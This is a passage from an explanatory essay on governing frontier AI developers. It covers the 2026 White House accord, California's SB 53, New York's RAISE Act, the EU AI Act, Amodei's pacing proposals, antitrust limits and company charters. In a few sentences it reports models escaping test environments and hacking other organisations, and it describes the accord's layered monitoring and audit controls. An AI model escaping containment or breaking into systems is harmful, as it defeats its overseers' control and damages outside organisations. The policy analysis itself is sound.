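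Mills reported on only two companies, and staff elsewhere may stay silent even if they are dissatisfied. The AI Safety Index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from criticising the company, and for suppressing dissent in other ways. Employees who fear such treatment may also avoid a survey unless they trust the people running it to protect their identities.

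## Agreements, laws and company charters meant to bind developers

The companies that made promises at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 faced no penalty for breaking them. Several of them made another such promise on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The accord, which is one page long plus a page of signatures, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these layers in detail.

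| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems |

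The accord also asks companies to stop their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in ways nobody intended (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models got out of their test environments. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models hacked other organisations, and that executives had dismissed those concerns (cited in Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Under the accord, such a warning should also reach directors who don't run the company.

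Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty if the executives and the directors both ignore it. In the earlier example, the developer would lose 5 by keeping its promise to pause, and public trust was worth 2. Even if the auditor caught every breach and the public heard about each one, the developer would lose only 2 by breaking its promise. It might lose less, because none of the four layers involves telling the public what the auditor found.

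The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, which is why Gan concluded that it could lower risk without slowing the race. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they will help define what the auditors look for. Cofone (2026) had already warned in June, in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, that AI companies were increasingly setting the standards for judging their own systems.

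The government has some arrangements of its own, but outsiders can't see much of them. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could use it when writing laws. Days after the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The accord puts no government agency in charge of checking the companies.

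It does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that voluntary commitments were never meant to be permanent, and that relying on them could lead to a decade of promises with none of them enforceable.

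### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises enforceable. Its main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a company doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires companies to report serious incidents and protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger.

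California's SB 53 penalizes a company for quietly breaking a rule in its framework, but the company still chooses what to promise. It can also weaken the framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic when, two months later, it dropped the promise to pause.

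A vague framework is also hard to enforce. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model this capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous.

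New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the state adopted duties close to California's, but with faster incident reporting (72 hours rather than 15 days) and larger fines for repeat violations. According to Quartz, Amodei treated both state laws as early templates in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

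The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the company must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Companies that sign must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risk stays within that limit. This is closer to a duty to hold a model back than anything in the California law, although the company again sets the limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

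| | Who checks | Largest penalty | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, its auditor and its board | None | No set procedure |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Legislators, and the company for its own framework |
| RAISE Act | A new state office and New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Legislators, and the company for its own framework |
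| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU legislators, and the company for its own framework |

Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million a year breaks its framework to release a model a month early, and this raises that month's revenue by 10%, or about $4.2 million. California's fine for one violation would not deter the company even if the state caught every breach. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $15 million, enough to deter the company if it expected more than a 28% chance of paying. The California fine matters even less for larger companies because it doesn't grow with revenue, though a prosecutor might find several violations in one release. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which could hurt a large developer far more than the fine.

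Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission could not fine these companies until August 2026, and by early December no frontier developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under any of the three laws. The laws may still have changed what companies do, since lawyers now review frameworks that safety staff used to write more freely. Legal review could lead companies to keep their promises more reliably or to promise less.

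### Amodei's speed limit

None of these laws sets a pace for AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

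Embedded evaluators would see things that an auditor who visits before a release would miss, such as how staff use an unannounced model. They might also make it easier for rivals to restrain each other, depending on what they are allowed to tell outsiders. If they can report only to the company, its rivals still won't know about hidden progress.

The speed limit would make a company that has trained a new frontier model wait before using it to help build a better one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days with each such model, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its version an experiment and would pay no fine for ending it.

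The delay to research is shorter than the wait, because research continues with the older model. Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, the company does half the work it could have done with the new model, and it then needs 7 days with the new model to do the rest. In general, if the new model multiplies research speed by k, a wait of T days delays research by T(1 − 1/k) days.

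Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while approaching a cliff in thick fog, when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. If each one doubles the speed of research, six waits of 14 days would delay the last generation by only 42 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by six to nine months, which is a serious slowdown if the models in between are dangerous and safety researchers can use the time. Häggström's criticism is therefore much stronger against Anthropic's experiment than against the proposed law.

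A waiting period is easier to check than a general duty to go slower, because an evaluator inside the company can see which model its researchers are using. Deciding what counts as capability research is harder. A team that asks a new model to find bugs in the company's training software could call this maintenance, security work or capability research.

### The leaked bill

Six weeks before that essay, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if that risk came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would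 have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

These conditions could be hard to meet in time. Evidence about a new model is usually ambiguous, as Anthropic said when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. A government might therefore strongly suspect a danger without being able to show a court that it was imminent. But a court would also protect companies from an official who wanted to punish one for political reasons. Anthropic had reason to want that protection, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

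Critics considered Anthropic's draft bill worse than the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, objected that Anthropic's bill made it much harder to block a model and set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could also pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. New York's garages competed for drivers in much the same way, even though they needed a licence. Banning payment for a good result doesn't help much when the evaluator wants the developer to hire it again.

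The draft would also have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act deals with disclosure and reporting. Anthropic said this part of the draft was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. By late November Amodei wanted a federal law to mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that states can't regulate AI alone, because it is central to national security and foreign relations.

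### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The rivals who backed Amodei's call for pacing might not hold back without a rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that would cut safety whatever its rival did would still vote for a rule binding both, because its payoff is 6 with the rule and 5 without it.

Antitrust law may forbid the leading developers from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. US law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay products or limit research looks a lot like one. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could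 not overrule it. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses.

Competition authorities have good reason to distrust rivals who say they are cooperating for the public good. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The companies had met to discuss technical standards. AI developers who met to set safety standards could likewise agree on weak ones.

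Any company can legally slow down by itself. Rivals can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all, and they can usually work together on how to test models, because courts weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. The accord's regular meetings carry fairly little legal risk if the companies discuss test methods, but much more if they discuss release dates. Trump's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law, since that would take an act of Congress.

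A developer's public promise to pause if its rivals do could work in an assurance game, but it may carry legal risk because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some public invitations to collude as unlawful. No court has decided how this applies to a pause for safety. A government that wanted the pause might never sue, but a private customer still could. For a company's lawyers, a law that applies to all developers is by far the safest way to slow down.

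### Protecting the leaders, or helping China

A company in the lead has a reason to favor a rule that keeps every developer in place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's claim that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should set its pace. He objects to companies writing the rules, not to having rules, and the leaked bill gives his objection some support.

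Whether a speed limit would protect the leaders depends on its wording. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law with the same wording would shrink the leader's advantage, because it would delay the leader's new model while a follower could use a model that caught up at once. A cap on every company's research would instead keep the companies in their current order. The costs of audits and evaluators fall more heavily on small companies, but SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. That exemption would also cover a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no sales, even though its models could be just as dangerous.

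The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei himself says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he rejects a full pause partly for that reason. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He also welcomes the AI incident hotline that the two governments agreed to in September.

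But the lead may not be large enough. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could delay American developers by six to nine months, and the scenario Gan used puts the follower only six months behind. If Chinese developers advanced entirely through their own work, a law like Amodei's could eliminate the whole lead. If they get most of their progress by learning from American models, as Gan's calibration implies, they would slow down too, and a leader that slows without stopping could stay ahead. The two sides of this argument mostly disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on American models, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. Export controls don't settle the question, because they limit computing power but not what a rival can learn from a published model.

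### Charters that put someone else in charge

A company can also bind itself by giving outsiders power over its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. That duty is so loose that directors can justify almost any decision under it, so it matters more who can remove them.

| | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
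|---|---|---|
| Power | Chooses and can remove some directors, a majority since 2026 | Chooses and can remove all directors |
| Financial interest | Trustees own no shares in Anthropic | Held about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025 |
| Who picks its members | The trustees | The foundation's board |
| Who can change the arrangement | A large enough majority of shareholders | OpenAI, subject to its agreements with two state attorneys general |

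Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold a special class of shares whose only function is to elect directors, and their share of the board grew in stages. Anthropic said in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei or stop a release themselves, but a board they control could do both. They have appointed directors but are not publicly known to have removed one.

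A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In 2023 Anthropic called this a failsafe for an untested design and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Investors can also see from this provision that the arrangement isn't permanent. Trustees who expect shareholders to overrule them may avoid the decisions the trust exists to make, and they have strong reasons to pick directors investors respect.

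OpenAI had a test of this kind in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, many apparently for Microsoft, and a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion was in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had full legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff and the investors. The dispute was not about a particular dangerous model, and the board might have kept more support if it had explained itself better.

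When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained several conditions before letting the plan go ahead. Directors must consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the business. Breaching the conditions could bring OpenAI into conflict with two state governments, a stronger threat than any Anthropic's trustees can make.

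Almost the same people sat on both boards after the restructuring, so the foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves. The foundation also gains from OpenAI's success. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A 26% stake would then be worth about $364 billion. If delaying a release lowered the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $3.6 billion that it could have spent on charity. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, its safety chief gave the public explanation, and it isn't publicly known whether the committee had used its power.

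A stock market listing changes these incentives in more than one direction. Anthropic's directors can now see every day what investors think of the company, and employees who can easily sell their shares have more to lose if the price falls. In late November the shares briefly traded below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold them, according to Parekh. Because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, it can't ignore such a fall for long. Altman seemed to have this pressure in mind when he said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

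But a listing also makes it easier for shareholders who care about the public purpose to enforce it. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a private benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose only if together they own at least 2% of its shares. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing lowers the requirement from $20 billion of shares to $2 million. Judges would still give the directors a great deal of freedom, and people who own no shares could not sue under this rule.

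Listed companies can also face lawsuits for misleading investors, which makes a false claim about safety testing more expensive. Anthropic has protected itself against part of this legal risk by warning in its prospectus, as Basu reports, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who lost money after such a disaster would find it hard to claim that the company had not disclosed the risk.
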